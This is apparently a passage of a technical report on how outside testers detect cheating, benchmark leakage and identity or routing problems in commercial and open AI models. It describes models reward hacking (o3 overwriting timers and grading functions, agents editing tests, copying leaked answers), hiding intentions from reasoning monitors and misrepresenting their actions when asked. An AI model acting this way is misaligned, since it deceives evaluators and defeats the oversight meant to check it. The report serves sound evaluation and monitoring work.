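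Baker and colleagues give another reason, besides the risk of distillation, why vendors might prefer to publish summaries. A vendor that shows customers raw reasoning must make sure the reasoning follows its content rules, and may be tempted to train the model to reason more acceptably. In their experiments, a model trained heavily to avoid a reasoning monitor's objections kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. If a separate model writes a summary for customers, the vendor can avoid training the raw reasoning in this way. This may keep the reasoning more informative for the vendor's own monitors, but outside testers benefit only if the vendor lets them read the raw reasoning.

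Differences in access can also affect comparisons between vendors' models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper, measured how well monitors could detect problems from different models' reasoning. Monitors tended to do better with OpenAI's models than with the other vendors' models that were tested through APIs. OpenAI can read its own models' raw reasoning. If another vendor's API returned only summaries, a low result could mean that the model reasoned less openly or the summariser left out the evidence. The comparison also included only tests without tools, so it may not apply to agents.

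### When reasoning made a monitor worse

AISI obtained a very different result in a simulated security setting. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it received only the actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning.

The monitor caught 81% of violations without the reasoning and 49% with it. One possible cause is that the monitor accepted the reasoning's plausible justification for each step instead of judging the action itself, but nobody has established this. According to Exame, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does not explain the decline or give the number of records in the comparison. Chance could plausibly explain a gap this large if there were only ten records, but probably not if there were 50.

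Exame also gives no false-positive rates. A monitor that reads justifications may become more reluctant to flag any run, honest or not, in which case a lower threshold might recover many of the missed violations. If the reasoning instead made violations and honest runs look more alike, changing the threshold would not help. AUROC could distinguish these possibilities because it does not depend on a single threshold.

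The choice of monitor may have mattered too. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said that this restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable, and risked correlated failures because models from the same family may miss the same problems. A Claude or Gemini monitor might have been less likely to accept GPT-6 Astra's explanations, but AISI could not give it the full reasoning while the restriction applied.

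Testers normally want to use one monitor for every vendor's models, because results from different monitors are harder to compare. Suppose AISI monitors Claude with one model and GPT-6 Astra with another, and catches more violations by Claude. Claude might commit more violations, or its monitor might be better at finding them. AISI could use an OpenAI monitor for both, but that monitor might share blind spots with only one of the two models.

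Exame also describes recent tests presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which reasoning helped a monitor find problems that it had missed when it saw only the actions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on how openly the agent writes about what it is doing and how readily the monitor accepts that account.

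A tester with records of both actions and reasoning can reduce the risk by running the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning added, and reviewing any run that either version flags. In AISI's simulation, this would have caught at least 81% of the violations, because the monitor caught that many from the actions alone. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, it would have caught at least 95%. Running both versions also produces more false positives. If each wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the two together will flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. With 900 honest runs, that is 45 to 90 false alarms.

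### Whether reasoning reflects what drove the answer

A monitor can only use what the model writes down, and several studies have measured how often models leave out of their reasoning something that influenced their answers. In a typical experiment, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

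Exame summarises an experiment of this kind that Anthropic published in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

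These rates may exaggerate how misleading the reasoning was. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in a 2026 paper, which Exame also describes, that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions it. When they applied other measures of faithfulness (how well reasoning reflects what influenced the answer), for some models more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful. A monitor looking for a leaked answer would still have trouble with such explanations, because they do not mention the leak.

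The hint studies resemble training leakage more than cheating by an agent. A model that remembers the answer to a benchmark question can still write a plausible derivation of it, so reasoning that doesn't mention having seen the question is weak evidence that the model hadn't seen it. A specific recollection, like GPT-5.2's of `edit_only`, is much stronger evidence that it had.

Agents may find it harder to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, because cheating often requires them to plan several steps. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but to alter a scoring program it usually has to find the program, work out how it calculates the score and decide what to change. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also suggests that reasoning may make cheating easier to detect.

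The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, the models often did not mention cheating in their reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it anyway. A monitor could use reasoning like that to tell a deliberate violation from a misunderstanding of the rules, but it would need to see the model's actions to find cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. AISI's monitor read both the reasoning and the actions.

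Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, they described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Even when they admitted to the actions, they often presented them as permitted. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

Some 2026 models can also make their reasoning less revealing to monitors, although the evidence in OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests of models before release, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Testers should therefore be cautious about applying sensitivity figures from 2025 to current models.

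### TRACE

Xinpeng Wang, Nitish Joshi and colleagues introduced TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). It uses a model's reasoning to look for shortcuts without relying on the model to mention them. They assume that a shortcut takes less work than the intended task, so a model that uses one can produce a passing answer unusually early in its reasoning.

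The test works as follows:

1. Give the model a task and record its raw reasoning.
2. Cut the reasoning off at several points, for example after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length.
3. At each point, give the model the shortened reasoning and force it to answer immediately. Repeat this several times.
4. Score the answers with the same program that scores the full task, and calculate the share that pass.
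5. Plot the pass rate against the fraction of reasoning that the model was allowed to keep, and measure the area under the curve.

If r(f) is the pass rate when the model keeps a fraction f of its reasoning, the score is:

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 r(f)\,df$$

Here is an invented example with two models that both pass the full task.

| Share of reasoning kept | Pass rate, model A | Pass rate, model B |
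|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% | 90% |
| 40% | 10% | 100% |
| 60% | 30% | 100% |
| 80% | 70% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Area under the curve | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Model A seems to need most of its reasoning to solve the problem. Model B could pass after a fifth of its own reasoning, so the rest may have been unnecessary or written to justify an answer it already had. Perhaps the prompt contained the answer, or the scoring program accepted something easier than a real solution. A monitor might find nothing suspicious in model B's reasoning, because every step could be relevant and correct.

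Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested TRACE on models trained in settings with loopholes. TRACE detected cheating better than a 72-billion-parameter monitor on mathematics and a 32-billion-parameter monitor on programming, although both monitors could read the reasoning.

A high score does not prove that a model cheated, because the problem may have been easy for it, or it may have reached the answer early and used the remaining text to check it. The tester needs a baseline, such as the same model before the training that might have taught it the shortcut, or the same model on similar tasks without a loophole. Outside testers rarely have the earlier version of a commercial model, but they can sometimes write the similar tasks. Memorised answers could also raise the score, so TRACE might help reveal training leakage, but it would not distinguish leakage from other shortcuts.

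The method is also harder to use on agents, because an agent's reasoning is spread over many tool calls and the files change as it works. To force an answer halfway through, the tester would have to restore the files to their state at that point and score whatever code the agent then submitted.

TRACE asks much more of an API than a monitor does:

| What TRACE needs | Leading commercial models | Open-weight models that the tester runs |
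|---|---|---|
| The raw reasoning as text | No, only summaries or encrypted blocks | Yes |
| A way to cut the reasoning at a chosen point | No, because testers cannot edit encrypted reasoning | Yes |
| A way to make the model answer from the shortened reasoning | No | Yes |
| Many answers at each cut | Yes, but the tester pays for each one | Yes, with enough hardware |
| A program that scores the answers | Yes, the tester's own | Yes, the tester's own |

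An outside tester can therefore run TRACE on open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, but not on the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Summaries can't replace the full reasoning text. If a tester cut a summary in half and put it in a new prompt, the model would be responding to an account of its reasoning that it didn't write, and the cut might fall at a different stage of the work than it would in the full text.

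Testers need readable reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Anthropic did not allow prefilling in its reasoning mode. For open-weight models on a commercial host, the tester has to check that the host supports both. If the tester cuts the reasoning at ten points and collects ten answers at each, a benchmark of 500 questions requires 50,000 answers in addition to the original runs.

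For closed models, a tester can make a cruder comparison by running the same questions at different reasoning-effort settings. If a model scores almost as well at the lowest setting on problems that should need long reasoning, it may have a shortcut or remember the answers. But a model on a low setting can choose a more efficient approach from the start, while TRACE interrupts reasoning the model has already produced. A small drop in score might therefore mean only that the model needs less reasoning than the tester expected.

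## Tool-call logs and searches run on the vendor's servers

A monitor can catch some cheating without seeing the agent's reasoning, but it needs a record of what the agent did. Testers can record this themselves when they run the agent's tools. When the vendor runs the tools, testers rely on what the vendor reports, which often leaves out the text of the web pages the model read.

### Client-side and hosted tools

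With a client-side tool, such as `run_command` in the Django example, every action passes through the tester's software, so the tester knows each call the model made and the result it received.

With a hosted tool, the tester only switches the tool on. Anthropic's web search works like this:

1. The tester lists the tool in the request, with any limits on the number of searches or the sites that Claude may use.
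2. Claude decides whether to search, and writes a query.
3. Anthropic's servers run the search and give Claude the results.
4. Claude may repeat steps 2 and 3 several times within the same request.
5. The API returns Claude's answer and a record of the searches.

Everything the tester learns about steps 2 to 4 comes from the record in step 5.

A client-side log can have gaps too. A command like the one GPT-5 used to look up a Cybench answer can leave a web address and the answer in the log, but not the rest of the page. A tester who controls the test environment can also record its network traffic, but can't record the traffic from a search that runs on a vendor's servers.

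### What hosted tools return

OpenAI's API records three search actions: searching the web, opening a page, and looking for text within a page. According to OpenAI, the record of a search usually includes the queries, but not always. The answer comes with the addresses the model cites, and a tester can request the complete list of addresses it consulted, except in the older Chat Completions format. OpenAI's guide describes raw results only for image searches and mentions no field for the text of web pages.

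Anthropic reports more about each result but encrypts the page text. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists the query and each result's address, title and date of last update. The page content arrives as an encrypted block, which the tester's software must send back unchanged if the conversation continues. When Claude cites a page, the response also quotes up to 150 characters of it. Results are also encrypted when testers use Claude through Google's cloud, according to Google Cloud's *web search*.

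Anthropic has a second tool for opening a page at a known address. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that the tool retrieves the page's full text, and a sample response from Anthropic includes that text in readable form, with the time of retrieval. A tester can therefore read any page that Claude opens with this tool, but not the text that came with the search results.

Google's Gemini Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, showed less when Wang and colleagues tested it in 2026. They could get only its final answers, its summaries and the addresses of the pages it visited.

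| Record | OpenAI web search | Anthropic web search | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Usually | Yes | No |
| Addresses | Cited pages, or all pages on request | All results | Visited pages |
| Page text | No documented field | Encrypted, except for short quotations | No |

Hosted code tools are generally easier to inspect. Anthropic's *code execution tool* describes a response that alternates between the commands Claude ran and their results, and the output and any error messages are readable in a sample from Anthropic. OpenAI lists the outputs of its hosted code interpreter as an optional part of a response, so a tester who does not request them may have an incomplete record.

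Testers also have to check for failed searches. When a search fails, Anthropic's API still marks the overall response as successful and puts an error code inside the search record. A search that finds nothing returns an empty list. Testers whose software checks only the overall status could mistake a fault in the search service for the model's failure to find the answer.

### Filtering, summaries and sub-agents

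Even a log that lists every search may not show what the model read. In recent versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude by default writes code to filter the results and sees only what the code keeps. The code may discard a page that contains a leaked answer, so a tester who sees only the page's address could flag a run in which the model never saw the answer.

Testers may not be able to read the filter's output. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library, describes a code result with encrypted output for this combination of code and web search. A tester can turn filtering off by setting the search tool's `allowed_callers` option to `direct`. Another option, `response_inclusion`, can remove the filtered searches from the response. The default keeps them, and a tester has little reason to change it because removing them doesn't reduce token use.

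Claude's search tools also depend on where the model is hosted. On Google's managed service or Microsoft's Azure servers, it has only the basic tool, without filtering. Two testers could therefore run the same questions on the same Claude model and get different records, and perhaps different scores, because the model read whole results in one test and extracts in the other.

Records of long tasks can also have gaps when software replaces old messages with a summary. If the tester's software does this, it can save the originals, but it should also save the summary, because that is all the model then has of those messages. If the vendor's servers do it, the tester may not be able to find out what the summary left out. An agent might read an answer at step 10 and submit it at step 60, after a summary has reduced the page to "found the relevant value".

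Some agents also delegate parts of a task to sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model. The main agent may receive only a short report from each one. If a sub-agent searched for and found the answer key, the search would be in its own log, and the main log would contain only a plausible finding. A tester who runs the sub-agents can collect their logs and link them to the main run. If the sub-agents run on a vendor's servers, the tester again depends on the vendor for those logs.

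### Scale AI's study of answers on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that evaluates models and supplies training data, measured how often agents found a test's answers on Hugging Face. They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

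The API returned the address of every source an agent retrieved. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if any address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. They asked each GPQA question four times, so the GPQA figures count answers instead of questions.

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 84 of 2,500 (3.4%) | 52 of 4,326 (1.2%) | 42 of 1,792 (2.3%) |
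| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 of 2,497 (3.4%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.1%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.9%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 of 2,379 (3.4%) | 43 of 4,326 (1.0%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.2%) |

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the test, and submitted that one instead.

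The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence than the first comparison because the questions stayed the same. The researchers also found an effect on GPQA for Sonar Deep Research that the first comparison had missed.

The effect on total scores was small. If 3.4% of HLE questions were contaminated and accuracy on those fell by 15 percentage points, the total score would fall by about half a point. CAISI's *Background* reports a 15% fall in the models' performance without mentioning that it applied only to the contaminated questions. Han and colleagues argue that even small effects can matter on HLE, where o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points.

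Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Some of the later pages may have contained copies or discussions of the questions, but others could have been legitimately useful. Perplexity's date filter also relied on information that some pages lack.

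The address check would miss a copy of HLE with an unrelated name, and it could wrongly flag a Hugging Face dataset about athletes, because "athletes" contains the letters "hle".

The study was possible because Perplexity's API lists the addresses it retrieves, which let the researchers find the affected questions, and can filter sites, which let them measure the effect. They also tried Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, and their APIs had too few filters for the full set of experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic now let testers block chosen sites, so the main blocking experiment should work with their hosted search tools.

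### What a tester can learn from one search

Suppose a tester turns on hosted search and gives a model a multiple-choice question from a medical exam. The model searches once and picks the correct answer. The tester's conclusions depend on which parts of the search the vendor reports.

| What the tester can see | Reasonable conclusion | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A query about the disease and its treatment | The model was researching the subject | A result may still have contained the exam answer |
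| A query with the benchmark's name and the word "answers" | The model was probably looking for the test | The search may have found nothing useful |
| The address of a medical journal | An answer key is unlikely | The article may be the one that the question came from |
| The address of a dataset named after the benchmark | A copy of the test was among the results | The model may not have read the part with this question |
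| Page text with the question and its marked answer | The model had the answer before it responded | The model might have answered correctly anyway |

OpenAI's search would usually give the tester the query, and the tester could request the addresses. Anthropic's would give both, plus short quotations from any pages Claude cited. Neither would normally provide the evidence in the last row unless Claude had opened the page with the separate fetch tool.

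Wang and colleagues' study shows how much the page text matters when checking for leaks. They ran Tongyi Deep Research on medical benchmarks and looked for suspicious addresses in its search results, such as exam websites and dataset hosts. On MedQA, these appeared for 401 of 1,273 questions. The researchers then used another model to check the text the agent had retrieved, and found the question's answer in only 34 of those cases. Their check probably missed some leaks, since it found only 83% of the leaked answers on another benchmark, but in most of the 401 cases the agent had evidently not retrieved the answer.

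Addresses also didn't reliably show whether the agent had benefited. Tongyi was right on 88% of MedQA questions with a suspicious address and 93% of those without one, perhaps because harder questions led it to search more. Page text containing the answer had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent had the correct answer in 19% of cases on the turn when it retrieved such a page and in 79% one turn later. Some of this rise may have come from the agent starting to commit to answers, because the researchers counted a turn with no answer as wrong. But after a search that returned only a suspicious address, accuracy fell from 28% to 17%.

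A tester who has only page addresses can try opening the pages. Wang and colleagues did this for Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions and found that for 60 of them it had visited a page with both the question and the answer. However, a page can change or disappear between the test and the check. Han and colleagues asked for several of the HLE copies they had found to be removed or restricted, which protects the benchmark but makes old logs harder to verify.

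Even page text can't show that the model needed the leaked answer. Gemini Deep Research scored 99% on the 100 questions with search and 97% without it, so without search it still answered at least 57 of the 60 exposed questions correctly, whether through medical knowledge or training leakage. To measure how much finding the leaked answers helped, the tester has to repeat the affected questions with search off or the relevant sites blocked, as Han and colleagues did.

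### CAISI's review of its own logs

CAISI could look for a wider range of cheating because it had complete records of its agents' tool use. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI had three models review each transcript. The models received the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, along with the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10 and identified the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating.

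Besides the SWE-bench Verified cases, the review found four successful uses of online solutions on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI ran different numbers of attempts for different models, so these counts can't be compared as rates.

In CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, and the scoring program checks whether the attack had the required effect. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data, and the server stopped responding. The scoring program accepted this because it checked only whether the server was down. A reviewer had to see the command to discover that GPT-4o had not used the vulnerability. Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini and o1 also passed some CVE-Bench tasks in unintended ways.

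Many other attempts to cheat failed. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing answers on Cybench tried it on at least one task, but none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, most often o4-mini, with eight instances. The edits had no effect because the benchmark restores the original tests before scoring. A tester who looked only at scores would have missed these failed attempts, which can reveal a loophole before a more capable model exploits it.

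CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers at first often flagged legitimate solutions, especially in hacking puzzles, where answers can be in many places. Giving the reviewers the intended solution and writing clearer rules for the agents both helped considerably. CAISI did not measure how many cases the final system missed.

Sharing logs between organisations can also reveal differences in how they run a test. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had access. The benchmark's documentation had not made clear which setup was preferred.

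### METR's examples of altered scoring code

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes more direct interference with scoring. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the scoring software timed the program and compared its output with a known correct answer. o3's code searched the scoring software's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time.

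In another run, o3 changed what "equal" meant in the software library that the scoring program used, so that any answer would match the correct one. In a third, it replaced the function that judged programming solutions with one that always reported success. o3 made each of these changes in code it wrote, which METR could read.

*METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces METR's counts for an early version of o3. RE-Bench contains AI research tasks, and HCAST is a broader set of mainly software tasks.

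| Tasks | Runs with cheating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a graphics-processor program | 6 of 24 | Overwriting the timer |
| Build a system that solves programming problems | 12 of 28 | Replacing the function that judges solutions |
| Speed up a script that fine-tunes a model | 21 of 21 | Computing the result in advance and storing it |
| All RE-Bench tasks counted | 39 of 128 | |
| All HCAST tasks | 8 of 1,087 | Hiding data in a modified type of list |

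Cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench than on HCAST because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. METR also searched the two collections differently. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores, then read every run of any task where it had found cheating this way. Most HCAST tasks are scored pass or fail, so no score stands out, and METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to flag suspicious runs for people to review.

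METR compared the two methods, a model reviewer and a check for high scores, on an older set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. Both found the same two cases of cheating. The reviewer also found two cases that the score check missed, and missed one that the score check found. Both may have missed others. The comparison is too small to give a useful estimate of the share of cheating each method catches, but it supports METR's warning that its counts could be much too low.

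Even with complete logs, some cases were open to interpretation. In one task, o3 often wrongly assumed that it had been given the answers to the programming problems, and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating because o3 might have learned to do it by cheating in training, but acknowledged that the label was debatable. METR left another RE-Bench task out of the total because it couldn't tell whether models were deliberately using forbidden operations or had forgotten the instructions.

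Clearer instructions did not remove the need to check the logs. When METR added a line to the fine-tuning task telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, most runs still included a plan to cheat.

### Replacing hosted tools with client-side tools

A tester can get the missing records by turning off hosted tools and giving the model versions that run on the tester's own computers. For web research, the tester could write one function that queries a search engine and another that downloads pages, and save everything both functions return. Software can then search the saved pages for the test questions, or block pages with leaked answers before the model reads them.

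A search engine's date filter does not reliably block leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that such filters are insufficient for credible tests of past forecasts, and recommended stronger safeguards or a frozen, dated copy of the web. A frozen copy also lets a second tester repeat an experiment with the same pages, but it is unsuitable for questions about current events.

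Some tests don't need web search. CAISI found that its agents used the internet mostly to install software, so it now runs coding tests offline. Its cybersecurity tests allow agents to install software and visit approved sites.

The main disadvantage of client-side search is that the tester no longer measures the product that customers use. The choice of search system can greatly affect leakage. On the 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research found 60 answers, while Step Deep Research, a Chinese agent, found nine. Wang and colleagues suggest that Step's search system was less likely to find English-language copies of the test. A third agent, Valyu, found none, apparently because it searched medical literature instead of the general web. But on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from that literature, Valyu's leakage rate was 78%.

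A client-side tool could even introduce leaks that the hosted one avoids. Han and colleagues suspected that the hosted search tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rarely returned Hugging Face links because the tools could not read the site's dataset pages. A tester's own tool might be able to read those pages.

Client-side tools are better for comparing how well two models reason, because both models can use the same search system and the tester can check every page it returns. Hosted tools are necessary for measuring how well a vendor's product answers questions. When using hosted tools, the tester can request all the optional records, block sites known to host the benchmark, and repeat suspicious questions without search. Running a sample of questions with both kinds of tools would show how much the score depends on the tools, though a difference in scores could come from better search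 results or more leaked answers.

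## Model identity, settings and token counts

A tester with complete tool logs can still reach the wrong conclusion if they don't know which model produced the answers. Most checks for leakage and cheating combine many answers and assume they all came from one model at one setting. ConStat, for example, compares a model's scores on two benchmarks. If the host replaces the model between the two, ConStat can report leakage just because the first model was better. Counts of cheating can also be wrong, because the tester may attribute one model's cheating to another.

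### Names, versions and fingerprints

The basic evidence of a model's identity is the `model` field in each response. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an OpenAI response that gives the model as `o4-mini-2025-04-16`, where the date identifies the version. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation, but its *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each newer name still refers to one fixed version. Some older short names, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, point to the latest dated version instead.

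A model's behaviour can change even when its version is fixed. Anthropic warns that it can change the software around a model, including the safety classifiers and the sampling code. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in this software degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the worst point. In November, Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) that text from three existing models carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies it as AI-generated. Some watermarks change how often a model picks particular words, so adding one could change its answers even though the model is the same.

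In 2023, OpenAI introduced `system_fingerprint`, a code that changes when OpenAI alters its systems in ways that may affect outputs (*How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, 2023). It accompanied `seed`, a setting meant to make random sampling repeatable. A developer who logged the fingerprints reported in *AI model fingerprints are not unique* that four requests to one model returned two different ones, so a new fingerprint does not necessarily mean a new version. The o4-mini response has no fingerprint, and a user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* noted that OpenAI's newer request format has no `seed` setting. xAI returns a fingerprint with every response and changes it whenever any part of the system changes, according to Glama's *System Fingerprint*.

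| Information | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | `model`, where each current name has one fixed version | `model`, often with a date |
| Server configuration | No field in sample responses | `system_fingerprint` in the older format, sometimes empty |
| Reason for stopping | `stop_reason`, with seven possible values | `finish_reason` in the older format, `status` and `incomplete_details` in the newer one |
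| Token counts | Input and output, listed by attempt if a second model took over | Input and output, with a separate count for reasoning |
| Safety intervention | A refusal, usually with a category, or a `fallback` block | A different name in `model`, or a `cyber_policy` error |

### Stop reasons and token limits

The stop reason helps a tester distinguish a wrong answer from an unfinished one. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values, two of which mean that Claude reached a token limit. Another, `pause_turn`, means that a hosted tool such as web search has reached its limit, ten rounds by default. Claude will continue if the tester's software sends the response back, but software that treats the pause as the end will grade an unfinished search.

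Claude can also return an empty answer with the normal stop reason. This typically happens when the tester's software adds text immediately after a tool's result. A tester might think the model had given up, or was even sandbagging, when the cause was the format of the request.

Token limits can cause similar confusion. OpenAI counts reasoning and visible text towards the same limit. The o4-mini response used 2,950 tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning. With a limit of 2,500, the model would have run out before it started to answer. If rewritten questions need more reasoning than the originals, a tight limit will cut off more of the answers to them, and the model's better score on the originals could be mistaken for a sign of leakage.

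### Requests that a safety system stops or reroutes

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of request that Claude's safety classifiers may decline. They include cybersecurity, biology and work on competing AI models, and the document warns that harmless work can trigger any of these three. Tests of hacking and AI research are therefore especially likely to run into refusals.

In UK AISI's Inspect software, a refusal usually scores zero by default, which *Fallbacks*, also from UK AISI, describes as indistinguishable from a genuine failure. Inspect has an option that records refusals as errors instead. Refusals also distort cheating rates. If a classifier stops 20 of 100 runs at the start and the model cheats in 8 of the others, the rate is 8% of all runs but 10% of the runs in which the model had a chance to cheat.

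If the tester has chosen to have another Claude model answer declined requests, the response gives the second model's name, and a `fallback` block marks where it took over. For about an hour after that, the API sends later turns in the conversation straight to the second model. No model declined these turns, so they have no `fallback` block and are easier to misread.

Suppose Claude Fable 5 declines step 12 of a hacking task, Opus 4.8 takes over, and Opus edits the scoring code at step 40. A tester who logged only the name of the requested model would blame Fable for the cheating. To avoid this, the tester has to save the `model` field from every response, as Inspect does. A second run that starts with the same prompt might skip Fable altogether, because the API identifies a conversation by a hash of its earlier content.

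OpenAI has sent some requests to a different model from the one the tester chose. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its classifiers send high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. Users can see this in a notice in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in the `model` field, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). In the February 2026 thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a user reported being rerouted even after verifying their identity for cybersecurity work. A logged response in the thread shows the model name `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`.

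In a test, rerouting like this could look like sandbagging. The model would appear to do well on ordinary programming and worse on hacking, as would a model that was hiding its ability to hack. If the tester read the reasoning summaries to find out why, those summaries would describe GPT-5.2's reasoning.

If an organisation's traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may also temporarily withdraw its access to certain models and return the error `cyber_policy`. A long run of hacking tests could plausibly trigger this partway through. The remaining tasks would then fail, and the score would depend on the order in which the tester ran the tasks.

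### The same model on different hosts

The response fields are less useful when a host runs the right model badly. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition through several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores from 36.7% to 93.3%. The lowest score came from CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% because its software ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium instead of high. The score rose to 93.3% after Microsoft fixed this.

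Epoch AI, a research group, found more faults of this kind when it ran open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Some hosts returned empty or incomplete answers before reaching the token limit, and others enforced a lower limit than they advertised. When Epoch AI used Amazon's service through OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting did not arrive correctly, and gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels.

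A tester who looks for memorised answers by comparing scores at different effort levels could mistake that last fault for leakage. On Amazon's service, gpt-oss-120b would have appeared to show leakage on any test. The tester could have caught the mistake by checking whether the number of reasoning tokens rose with the effort setting.

### Testing whether two sets of answers match

When the fields aren't enough, a tester can compare the service's answers with answers from a reference, such as the published weights or the same API last month. Sampling is random, so the two sets can differ even when the same model produced both. The tester therefore checks whether they could have come from the same probability distribution.

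Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, answer this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first need a score, k, for the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, and use the number of positions at which the answers have the same character or token. If p and p′ are answers from the reference and q and q′ are answers from the service, then:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

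Here 𝔼 means the average. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 10. The MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. The tester can find out how large a value chance could produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two sets and recalculating the MMD.

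The researchers simulated services that had watermarked a model's output or quantised the model (stored its weights less precisely to save money). With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-positive rate of 5%, the test had a median sensitivity of 77.4%. It always detected a switch to a different model, except for some within the Llama family, where sensitivity was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged a service only if its answers differed from those produced by Meta's weights at each of two common levels of precision. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all four of Perplexity's. On one task, the answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

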